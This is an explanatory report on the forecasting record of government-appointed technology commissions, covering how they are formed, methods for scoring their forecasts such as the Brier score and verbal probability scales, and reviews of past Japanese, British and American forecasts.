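# The forecasting record of official expert commissions on technology

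## What is an official expert commission, and what does it predict?

An official expert commission is a panel of experts that a government or legislature asks to study a question and report back. Governments have used such panels for everything from gambling to the closure of military bases. Since the 1960s they have also asked them about technology, including whether automation will destroy jobs, how computer networks will affect a country, when vehicles will drive themselves, and whether computers can translate. The panels published their answers under their members' names, so anyone can check how accurate they were. Many people suspect that these panels expect too much of machines that must act in the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars, and are surprised by software. Testing this requires knowing how the panels reach their conclusions, because a committee vote and a survey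 of five thousand engineers produce rather different kinds of results, even though both are called expert forecasts.

### Commissions created by statute

The most formal kind of commission is created by law. *Congressional Commissions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts more than 170 that the US Congress has created since 1989. Congressional leaders, the president or cabinet members choose the experts, and Congress often reserves seats for particular interests. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus, 2022) found panels of 5 to 33 members, with deadlines ranging from under six months to three years or more. Setting up the office and hiring staff can take six months of that time.

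Most of these laws don't specify how members should agree on their text, so a simple majority usually decides. A few set a higher threshold. Congress required 11 votes out of 17 for anything in the report of its 1997 commission on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Straus warns that members who need wide agreement may retreat to "more general statements that are less likely to generate wide dissent". Forecasts worded that vaguely are hard to check later.

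The best-known technology commission of this kind is the U.S. National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which Congress set up in August 1964 through *Public Law 88-444* (1964) to study automation. The president was to name fourteen people from outside government, with the Senate's consent, including at least four drawn equally from labour and management. Congress wanted the report by 1 January 1966. According to the letter that opens the report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the Senate approved the members only in late January 1965, they met for two days a month, and they reported in February 1966. They therefore had about a year to look ten years ahead. They called the text their "combined judgment and general agreement", which did not bind each member to every detail, and a few members put their disagreements in footnotes.

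Few of the commission's members were specialists in forecasting or even in economics. A writer in The New York Review of Books counted two economists among the fourteen, and noted that management, labour and the "so-called Public Interest" split ten of the seats evenly. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, one of the members who knew most about computers, joined in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM made and sold them.

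### Academy committees

Governments also refer questions to national academies. In the United States these are the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that grew out of a charter Congress granted in 1863. The National Academies' *Our Study Process* describes the procedure. Staff and the sponsor, usually a federal agency, agree on a written "statement of task". Staff then gather nominations for the committee, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list of members. Members are unpaid, serve as individuals rather than delegates, and disclose their financial interests. They hear evidence mostly in public and deliberate in private. Outside experts review the draft anonymously, and the committee must respond to their comments but need not accept them. Every member then signs off on the report, and the sponsor gets no chance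 to suggest changes.

An expert commission produces a consensus report, whose text all or nearly all members have agreed to. A member who cannot agree may write a dissent. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) is a recent example, with ten authors, most of them economists and computer scientists. It took years to produce. Congress requested the study in its defence act for 2021, the committee met in person in March 2023 and nine times online, and the report is dated 2025. Between the request and the March 2023 meeting, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language.

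Some of the National Academies' rules are hard to reconcile with prediction. *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* commits the institution to refusing work "for which an evidence base is insufficient". The National Academies also ask reviewers to check that a committee admits when a conclusion rests mainly on its collective opinion. Evidence about what will happen decades from now is always insufficient in some sense, so such rules probably push committees towards describing the present and recommending further research. However, the academies do not revise old reports or remove them from their websites, which makes the reports easier to score.

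### Ministers' inquiries

A president, minister or agency head can also set up a panel without a law. That person picks the members, defines the question and sets the deadline. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, such panels typically report only to the president or agency head who created them, whereas a congressional commission reports to Congress. No general rule governs how members decide on the text of their report.

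A commission can be as small as two people. In late 1976 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, asked Simon Nora, a senior finance official, for advice on how computers would affect French society. Nora and a younger colleague, Alain Minc, delivered their report about a year later. Two authors don't need a voting rule and can make bolder claims than fourteen can, but they have no other members to talk them out of those claims.

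### Government-run Delphi surveys

In a Delphi survey, experts make a group forecast without meeting. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, developed the method because expert panels often go wrong when their members deliberate together. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes how a forceful member sways the others, or everyone drifts into agreement because it is comfortable. In a Delphi survey, the experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. The organisers send them an anonymous summary of the answers, and each expert may then revise their own. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The group's forecast is normally the median answer.

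Japan has the longest-running government programme. Its National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the science ministry, has run a survey about every five years since 1971, mainly to supply material for the national science and technology plan (Kurogi 2025, *第12回科学技術予測調査*). The latest exercise took three years. For *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), 74 experts in seven subcommittees drew up 702 topics, each a piece of research or technology that might arrive by 2050. NISTEP put the topics online in February 2019, and 6,697 people replied. In May it showed them the first results and asked again, and 5,352 answered. Respondents chose a five-year band for when a topic would come true, with "2051 or later" as the last option. The published date is a summary of thousands of separate choices, so nobody had to agree to a text.

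Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that, in the second round of the previous Japanese survey, the expected date moved two or three years later for about a fifth of topics, and the spread of answers narrowed for about half. A narrower spread does not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate, and the National Research Council reports that some researchers worry the push for consensus discards useful dissent.

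More basically, respondents can only date the topics that the subcommittees list. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the Japanese topics for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". They found 13 matching topics in the 1987 survey, one in 2005, none in 2010, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. A keyword search will miss topics that describe AI in other words, but the 2010 survey contains no forecasts about AI under that name.

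### Three kinds of forecast, and advice

Whatever its form, a panel usually mixes several sorts of claim in one report. Suppose a commission on warehouse robots reported in 2000 (the example is invented). It might have written all of the following:

| Kind of statement | What it is about | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability forecast | What a technology will be able to do by a given time | "By 2010 a robot will pick any item from a mixed bin as reliably as a person." |
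| Deployment forecast | How widely people will use it by a given time | "By 2015 half of all large warehouses will use such robots." |
| Impact forecast | What its use will do to jobs, output or society | "By 2020 robots will have cut warehouse employment by a fifth." |
| Recommendation | What somebody should do | "The government should pay to retrain warehouse workers." |

Suppose an engineer builds the robot in 2009, but it costs so much that only one warehouse in twenty has bought it by 2015, and online shopping doubles the number of warehouse jobs. The commission would be right about capability but badly wrong about deployment and impact. Suppose instead that a recession cuts warehouse employment by a fifth while hardly any warehouses have robots. A careless reader would credit the commission with predicting the fall. The retraining scheme could be worth its cost in either case. Because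 a recommendation can be wise or foolish but cannot come true, scoring rules have to leave it out.

Real reports don't separate capability, deployment and impact this neatly. NISTEP asks its experts for two dates per topic, one for "scientific/technological realization" and one for "social realization", which it defines as the point at which people can use the technology as a product or service. For agricultural robots that replace humans, the 2019 answers were 2026 and 2029. The two dates resemble the split between capability and deployment, but a single firm selling a single model would seem to satisfy the second definition, which leaves open how many farms will have a robot. Alongside batteries and weather radar, the same list of topics includes a large impact forecast, a society in which AI has automated most work and about 30% of the working generation does not work.

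Politicians tend to want the impact forecast most, and it is the hardest to make, because it depends on the other two and on everything else in the economy. The National Research Council defines technology forecasting as covering a technology from its invention to its "rate of diffusion", which leaves out effects on jobs. But in 1964 the U.S. Congress asked the automation commission which kinds of worker displacement were likely "during the next ten years". This was the only one of the five tasks in the law with a horizon, the period a forecaster allows for a forecast to come true. The others concerned the past and present, the general pace of change, unmet needs, and what to do.

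### Why governments ask

That balance of tasks is a hint that prediction may not be the main thing a government wants from a commission.

Sometimes a government appoints a commission to settle a dispute. Five times, Congress let a commission draw up the list of military bases to close, because each member would otherwise have defended the base at home. The automation commission, whose members included union leaders and industrialists, had a similar job. Its chairman, the economist Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that the belief that technology was a major source of unemployment was perhaps the concern "most responsible for the establishment of the Commission". The New York Review of Books said more bluntly that the government had appointed the commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

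A commission also buys time. Critics whom the Congressional Research Service cites call this blame avoidance: legislators get credit for taking up a hard subject without having to take a position on it. Sometimes the problem shrinks while the experts are still meeting. Unemployment stood at 5.4% when the push for the automation commission began, Bowen recalled, and was down to about 4% when it reported, by which time people had begun to worry about inflation. (Bowen thought the underlying questions just as urgent as before.)

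Commissions' forecasts also affect funding. NISTEP's surveys inform a national research plan, and a ministry that wants to fund a field, or stop funding it, is in a stronger position if a panel has endorsed the decision. The experts on such a panel often work in the field, which gives them some reason to find it promising.

The National Research Council says that a forecast can succeed without being accurate, as long as it leads to better decisions than no forecast would have. That seems fair, but this test is hard to fail because nobody can see what a government would have decided without the forecast, whereas outsiders can at least check its accuracy.

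### Which panels count

A commission counts as official here only if a government asked for it. City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026) describes a body that doesn't qualify, because two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Urban Institute, launched it in June 2026 without a government request. It still resembles an official commission, with 20 commissioners and a brief to advise policymakers, and it shares a member, the economist Michael Strain, with the academy committee of 2025.

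This report also excludes forecasts from consultancies, which may have services to sell to worried clients, and from companies, which may have products to sell. It excludes lone academics because they have no official mandate and no colleagues whose agreement they need. So many people publish forecasts about technology that somebody can always find one that came true, or one that looks idiotic. Official panels are few, and each has a mandate and a date on record. The report uses outsiders' forecasts only as comparisons, to examine whether a government would have done better to ask them.

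The famous official panels are not a fair sample of all official panels, because people remember the reports that went spectacularly wrong or looked prophetic. The table includes several of the famous ones. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) was an academy committee that judged machine translation for US government agencies. Gérard Théry, a former head of French telecommunications, wrote a report for the French prime minister, and the European commissioner Martin Bangemann led a group, mostly of industrialists, that reported to the European Union's heads of government. The table also includes two broad surveys of technology: Japan's, and the British foresight programme, which the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024) dates to 1994 and lists as a Delphi survey combined with other methods.

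| Case | Country | Year | Question | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress | United States | 1966 | What will technological change do to jobs and production? | Ten years |
| ALPAC | United States | 1966 | Does machine translation deserve more public money? | No fixed date |
| Nora and Minc's inquiry | France | 1978 | How will computers and networks change society? | No fixed date |
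| Théry's inquiry | France | 1994 | How should France build "information highways"? | 2015 |
| Bangemann group | European Union | 1994 | How should Europe prepare for the information society? | Mostly to 2000 |
| Technology Foresight Programme | United Kingdom | 1994 | Which technologies and markets will matter most? | Ten to twenty years |
| NISTEP Delphi surveys | Japan | Since 1971 | When will each of several hundred technologies arrive? | About thirty years |
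| Official studies of self-driving vehicles | Several | Various | When will vehicles drive themselves, and how many people will use them? | Differs by study |
| *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (academy committee) | United States | 2017 | What are information technology and AI doing to work? | No fixed date |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (academy committee) | United States | 2025 | What has changed since the 2017 study? | No fixed date |

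## How can a commission's report be scored?

Scoring a report means turning its prose into a list of claims that are each true or false by some date, then counting how many were true. Deciding what the panel claimed takes most of the work, because the members wrote for a minister and for each other, not for someone checking their claims decades later.

### From prose to claims

The scorer first copies out every statement about the future in the report, including the dull ones, but leaves out the recommendations. Each claim then needs a date by which to judge it. Four of the ten panels in the table above set no fixed date. For these, the scorer has to pick a period, say ten years, and apply it to every undated claim in the report. Otherwise it is too easy to choose whichever date makes the panel look good or bad.

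The next step is resolution, which means deciding whether a forecast came true, and it needs a written rule. For a hypothetical forecast that half of all large warehouses will use robots by 2015, the rule must specify how big a "large" warehouse is, whether a single robot counts, and which survey to use. Whoever writes the rule should not look up the outcome first, because someone who knows that the figure was 40% can unintentionally choose a definition of "large" that raises it above half.

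Some claims never get a workable scoring rule. The social scientist Fred Iklé discussed this problem in "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?", published in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a collection of early papers from a privately funded commission on the future. One of his examples is an academic committee on technological change. Such a committee can try to forecast employment figures or the cost of machines, usually not very well, but Iklé noted that a real one had recently failed to work out what to predict about the effects on society. Its unsolved questions included how to measure technological change and whether anyone could define automation precisely enough to count it. A scorer should mark such claims as unscorable and publish how many there are alongside the results.

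### Turning words into probabilities

Panels seldom give probabilities. They write "likely" or "may well", and the scorer has to convert the words into numbers. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that an official estimate of March 1951 called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A reader at the State Department asked what odds that meant. Kent had 65% in mind, and the reader had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The members of a commission could just as easily agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the odds.

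Official scales for expressing likelihood now exist, but they differ. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set one in *Analytic Standards* (2015). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set another for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

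| Phrase | ODNI | Mastrandrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

Ordinary readers don't reliably interpret phrases such as "very likely" as the writers intended. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers meant. When people saw the phrase alone, their best guesses fell within the range set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 59% of the time. That rose to 82% when the range was printed in brackets after the phrase. Guesses varied much more for "very unlikely" than for "very likely". Professionals also disagree. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely"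 to mean 50% or less.

In eight experiments with 4,150 people, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that readers inferred less agreement among scientists from negative phrases such as "unlikely" than from positive ones such as "a small probability" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*).

A scorer should choose a scale before starting, publish it, and score each hedged claim at both ends of its range. If the two scores lead to opposite verdicts on the panel, the wording was too vague to support either.

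Verbs such as "could" and "may" are harder to score than hedges. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate at all, and never to modify it, as in "distinctly possible". By that standard, a panel that writes "robots could replace most warehouse workers" has given no probability. Recording the claim as 50% would be a mistake, because it would treat an admission of ignorance as a definite forecast. Such claims belong with the unscorable ones.

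Several people should make these judgements separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues advised climate scientists to write down their own assessments before any discussion, for much the same reason that Delphi surveys keep experts apart. The same advice suits people grading forecasts. If they disagree about what a sentence meant, the published score should include the disagreement.

### The Brier score

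The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score. For one yes-or-no forecast it is

B = (p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a set of n forecasts the score is the average:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and lower is better. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

The method comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were learning to play the scoring system when they should have been studying the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, offered a score that rewards people for stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but announces p. The expected score is

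q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q, so reporting one's real belief gives the best expected score. A forecaster who believes 20% but reports 5% to sound decisive adds 0.0225 to the expected score.

A score means little without a baseline, a simple rival forecast to compare it with. Brier gave an example with ten forecasts, in which rain fell three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, where lower is better. Someone who knew only that it rains three times in ten, and so said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones of 0.095 and 0.21.) For technology, suitable baselines include "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". They also guard against a panel padding its report with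 safe claims, since, as Iklé pointed out, plenty of trivial and useless predictions come true.

### A White House forecast from 2016

In October 2016 the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or surpass people in broadly applicable intelligence by 2036. The report is a borderline case of an official expert commission, because a subcommittee of federal officials wrote it after public workshops and a call for comments. But the letter's forecast of a capability includes both a horizon and a probability word, which most panels do not provide.

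The letter is dated 12 October 2016, so the horizon ends on 12 October 2036. Holdren and Smith didn't give a number for "very unlikely". The ODNI and IPCC ranges for the phrase overlap between 5% and 10%, so those are reasonable values to try first.

| Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (the top of ODNI's range) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
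| 50% (a coin flip, as baseline) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A single 10% forecast will score either very well or very badly. Neither result is much evidence about the commission's judgement, because an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. If one of ten such events happened, the average Brier score would be a respectable 0.09. This is why a scorer wants to use every claim in a report, and preferably many reports.

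The phrase "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans" is harder to score. Elsewhere in the report, the National Science and Technology Council defined "General AI" as a system whose behaviour appears at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". That helps a little if the letter meant the same thing, but it is still unclear whether the person is an average adult or an expert in each task, whether one weak spot disqualifies a system that is far better than people at everything else, and whether controlling a robot's hands counts as cognitive. Two careful scorers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the claim for the same machine in 2036.

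The council also cited a survey that fits poorly with its own forecast. Half the AI researchers who answered thought human-level general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only four years after the forecast's horizon ends. Someone who accepted both 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2040 would have to put 40 percentage points of probability into those four years. The two estimates don't contradict each other, but it would be strange to believe both. The council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" and did not try to reconcile them with its own forecast.

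In late 2026, halfway to the deadline, a scorer has to leave the claim open. It can't be resolved in the council's favour until October 2036, though a machine that met the definition before then would resolve it against the council. Somebody using a loose enough rule could declare it resolved already. Anyone writing the rule now has also seen ten years of progress, so a blind rule is no longer possible. The best substitute is probably to write a strict rule and a loose one, publish both today, and report both results in 2036.

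Meanwhile, the evidence can go into a dated log. The council listed milestones that researchers thought might signal the approach of general AI. One was a robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Another was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can carry that knowledge over to Chinese and French, or to writing Russian poetry. Large language models have passed the second milestone, because a single model does all of those things. The housecleaning robot would need a trial against human cleaners in ordinary homes. Passing a milestone doesn't resolve the forecast, but it should raise a scorer's estimate of how likely the forecast event is. If that estimate is q, the 10% reading has an expected score of 0.01 + 0.8q, which is worse than the score of a 50% forecast once q passes 30%. Given how broad today's models are, 5% or 10% looks too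 low for anybody forecasting now, but that doesn't settle whether it was too low in 2016.

### Conditional and self-altering forecasts

Many claims are conditional. Donald Schon, writing in the same issue of Daedalus as Iklé, gave the example of a forecast that US clothing makers will widely adopt automatic knitting machines if the market for knitted goods keeps growing at its present rate. If the market shrinks, a scorer should record the claim as neither right nor wrong. A panel could avoid ever being marked wrong by adding enough conditions, so a scorer should score the condition separately where the members plainly expected it to hold. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly told climate scientists to judge the certainty of a cause and of its effect separately.

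A self-altering forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Iklé described a correction for this that the economist Herbert Simon had worked out for elections. Say a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and half a percentage point of voters desert to the underdog for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50%. (The numbers are invented.) A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the result will be 55%. The figure to publish is the one that survives its own publication:

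p = 60 − 0.5(p − 50), so p ≈ 56.7

Iklé added that forecasters usually lack the data to do this in practice. Commissions surely lack it too, since nobody knows how strongly a minister will react to a given paragraph. Suppose a panel reports that a field of research has poor prospects, the government cuts its funding, and the field stalls. The scorer should mark the forecast as correct but flag it, and should report the panel's total score with and without flagged claims.

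A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. One of Iklé's examples is a forecast that Americans will go without proper dental care in 2000 unless the country starts training more dentists. If the government trains them and teeth stay healthy, a naive scorer might record a false alarm. But the forecast applied only if the country didn't train more dentists, so it is void, though it may have been the most useful sentence in the report. Iklé, like the National Research Council decades later, judged predictions of this kind by whether they led to better choices.

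### Selection and hindsight

Collecting only their worst sentences can make commissions look foolish, so a scorer should choose reports by a rule, such as every academy report on computing in a given decade, and score each one in full.

Scoring claims too early can also distort the result. Before the deadline, a claim can be settled only if the event happens, which counts for panels that predicted it and against panels that ruled it out. A tally taken halfway through would therefore make sceptical panels look worse than they are and enthusiastic ones look better. Claims should stay out of the totals until their deadlines have passed.

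Hindsight bias is harder to remove, because once people know the outcome, it seems to have been obvious and a panel that missed it seems incompetent. Comparing the panel's report with what other informed people wrote in the same year can reduce this bias. If nearly all of them missed the outcome too, the panel did no worse than most of its contemporaries, although a minister who relied on its report was still misled.

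### Scoring omissions

The Brier score covers only the claims a panel made, so a panel that gets every claim right can score well despite leaving out the one development that mattered.

One way to find a report's omissions is to start with what actually happened. When the forecast period ends, people who haven't read the report write a final list of, say, the ten developments that mattered most in the panel's field. Other judges then check whether the panel forecast each item, mentioned it only as a possibility, or left it out. The result might be three forecast, two mentioned and five missing. The judges should run the same check on a rival document from the same year, because an omission is a more serious failure if the other document included the item. They should also record how much space each item got, because otherwise a panel could score well by mentioning everything once.

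Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two other contributors to the Daedalus issue, drew up something close to such a list for 1900 to 1933. It included the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of Communism and the Great Depression. They thought that a group speculating in 1900 would probably have missed most of these events.

Iklé suggested that panels leave things out because they forecast "where our shoe hurts". He noticed that the agenda of the commission he was writing for was almost identical to the programme President Johnson had announced the year before. The judges who draw up the list of ten have the same weakness, because they will favour whatever worries people at the time. Iklé suspected that by 2000 a new feat in space might interest the public no more than a new dam in Oklahoma, even if someone had predicted it accurately. It would be sensible to have a second group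 draw up a fresh list ten years later, and to trust the items on both lists.

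## What have systematic reviews of past technology forecasts found?

A handful of researchers have reviewed large sets of old technology forecasts and counted how many came true. Most of the overall success rates they report fall between about a third and three quarters, and much of that variation probably comes from their choice of scoring rules. Few of these reviews cover only official forecasts, and the largest that do are the Japanese government's reviews of its own surveys.

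### Britain's foresight programme

The British government launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994. Fifteen panels each reported on one area, and many thousands of people took part, according to *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a report by Parliament's science office, POST. Brandes later checked the forecasts of three panels in *The UK technology foresight programme* (2009). The experts had expected about two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction did.

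Judging forecasts by a fixed deadline is strict, because a technology that arrived in 2006 counts as a miss. But the experts had set the dates themselves, and those dates were much too early. Haste may have contributed to the errors. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, complained that "exceptionally tight timetables" had pushed panels to form conclusions before they had fully analysed their data. Three panels are a small sample, and the other twelve may have done better.

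### Japan's reviews of its own surveys

Japan's organisers began checking their old Delphi surveys with NISTEP's *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992), which included an assessment of the 1971 topics. They sorted the failures by cause. For example, holographic computer memories had proved too difficult technically, while a scheme to pool all patients' medical charts by region was held back by social and institutional restrictions.

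A much larger review followed in 2009. Twelve expert panels went through the five surveys published between 1971 and 1992, which contained 4,320 topics, counting repeats, and marked each topic "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized" (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). Yokoo's Japanese original (横尾 2010, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*) adds that the panels settled the marks by discussion, a procedure that Delphi surveys are meant to avoid.

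About 70% of the topics had come true at least partly. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) gives the results for each survey about twenty years after its publication:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The success rate of the 1992 survey is therefore 10% or 68%, depending on whether partly realised topics count. The panels used the label "partly realised" generously. The 1992 topics they put in that category by the end of 2009 included artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which respondents had expected in 2017, and a combined human effort to balance the Earth's heat budget. It is hard to see what progress had been made on the heat budget by then.

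The panels also did not compare predicted and actual dates because, Yokoo explains, they could not always establish when a technology had arrived. If respondents expected a technology in 1980 and it arrived in 2008, it counts as a success. The 70% figure therefore measures how often the experts chose things that somebody would eventually build, at least in part.

The share of full successes fell steadily from survey to survey. 未来工学研究所 (the Institute for Future Technology) suggests that this happened because the topics became harder, not because the experts got worse. In 1971, respondents expected 24% of topics to arrive relatively soon, but by 1992 they expected this of under 2%. Topics about widespread use also rose from 19% to 27% of the list. These topics depend on social conditions and are hard to assess, so judges often call them partly realised.

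Yokoo ranks the fields in words, without percentages:

- Environment, safety, health and life science had high success rates when partial successes counted.
- Information and communications technology had a high rate even when only full successes counted.
- Transport and energy had low rates.

The fields also differed in how often experts were too pessimistic. In the 1992 survey, respondents expected 46 life science topics, nearly half the field, to arrive only after 2009. The panels judged that 29 of them had at least partly arrived by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early.

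Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, and it accounted for more than three quarters of the failures in medicine and health. In transport, energy and construction, cost was often as important. Communications was unusual in that another technology had done the job in about 30% of the failures from the 1987 and 1992 surveys. For example, respondents in 1992 expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, by 2004, but people got worldwide digital connections by other means. That forecast would count as a success if it were scored on what users can do rather than on the technology it named.

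The 70% figure doesn't reflect some of the worst errors of timing. Respondents to the 1997 survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Shortly after they answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, cloned from a body cell. Yokoo treats this as a typical weakness of reporting the median answer, which a few far-sighted respondents barely change. Forecasts about cancer were instead too optimistic. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop tumours spreading by 1993. By 1992 the expected date was 2007 or 2011, depending on which group of specialists answered, and respondents to the survey published in 2010 expected a drug that could do this in 2023.

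未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) is a newer review that used better evidence. Researchers looked for press releases and news reports on 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. They put the unclear cases to a network of experts, then had specialists confirm the results. Again, about 70% of the topics had come true at least partly. The surveys' record is slightly better than this figure suggests, because 147 of the topics were left over from 1992 and earlier judges had already marked them as failures.

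None of these reviews is fully independent. The twelve panels of 2009 were also working on the next survey, and the Institute for Future Technology had set up the working groups for the 1992 survey. The topics are also not a neutral sample of possible technologies. In NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), the chair of the steering committee warned policymakers that experts had picked the topics for "their great potential and high expectations". Realisation rates also leave out technologies that the experts didn't list, such as AI in the 2010 survey.

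### The American report of 1937

Judgements of the best-known early official forecast rely much less on numbers. In 1937 a subcommittee under the sociologist William Ogburn gave President Franklin Roosevelt *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 450,000-word report, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. The website Old Magazine Articles says the group was most interested in ten inventions: television, fax, air conditioning, plastics, artificial rubber, artificial fabrics, factory-built houses, car trailers, long flights and cotton-picking machines.

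At least seven of these were common in American life or industry within a few decades. But the list doesn't include the electronic computer, antibiotics or the nuclear reactor, all of which were in use within ten years.

Even some of the better-founded ideas did not come into wide use after they were invented. Facsimile transmission, for example, could print a newspaper at home by radio. In a 1947 article quoted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, Ogburn doubted that this use would spread, because an ordinary printed newspaper was a cheap substitute. Forty years later, Japanese experts expected broadcast electronic newspapers to be in wide use by 2001. The panels that reviewed the topic attributed its failure to low demand.

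Inouye and Süsskind (1977), in *"Technological trends and national policy," 1937*, call the 1937 report "the first modern technology assessment", which praises the kind of exercise it was but doesn't judge its accuracy. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares predictions made by Americans in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts in the relevant subject did no better than anyone else, and predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

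### Mixed samples

Other reviewers have pooled forecasts from governments, companies and research institutes. Pooling gives them larger samples and lets them compare methods, but it mixes official panels with other forecasters.

One such project examined about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. Forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than those from other sources, but had similar success rates. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest,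 but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

Fye and colleagues also assessed separately whether a forecast event happened and when. Expert forecasts included the largest number of events that occurred, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date.

The same group of analysts later studied forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, in economics and population as well as technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used documents selected by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Ten of the sixteen documents in the final sample came from governments or international bodies. The analysts extracted 769 forecasts and dropped eight, mostly for vague wording. They could determine the outcomes of 435.

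Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would count as a success if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several methods combined | 7 | 7 | 100% |
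| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| Analysis of other sources | 1 | 8 | 13% |

The 16% success rate for expert opinion is weak evidence about commissions, because 60 of those 61 forecasts come from one document, an early Delphi survey that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran for RAND in 1964. Some of its forecasts were odd. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The lead of quantitative trend analysis also depends on a single document, a NASA study of space that got 19 of 28 forecasts right. Without it, the success rate for trend analysis drops to about 37%, level with models. The comparison is therefore largely between a few documents, which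 also dealt with different subjects.

Population forecasts did best at 41%, followed by natural resources at 40% and technology at 37%. Energy and environmental forecasts were around 30%, and economic forecasts were last at 18%.

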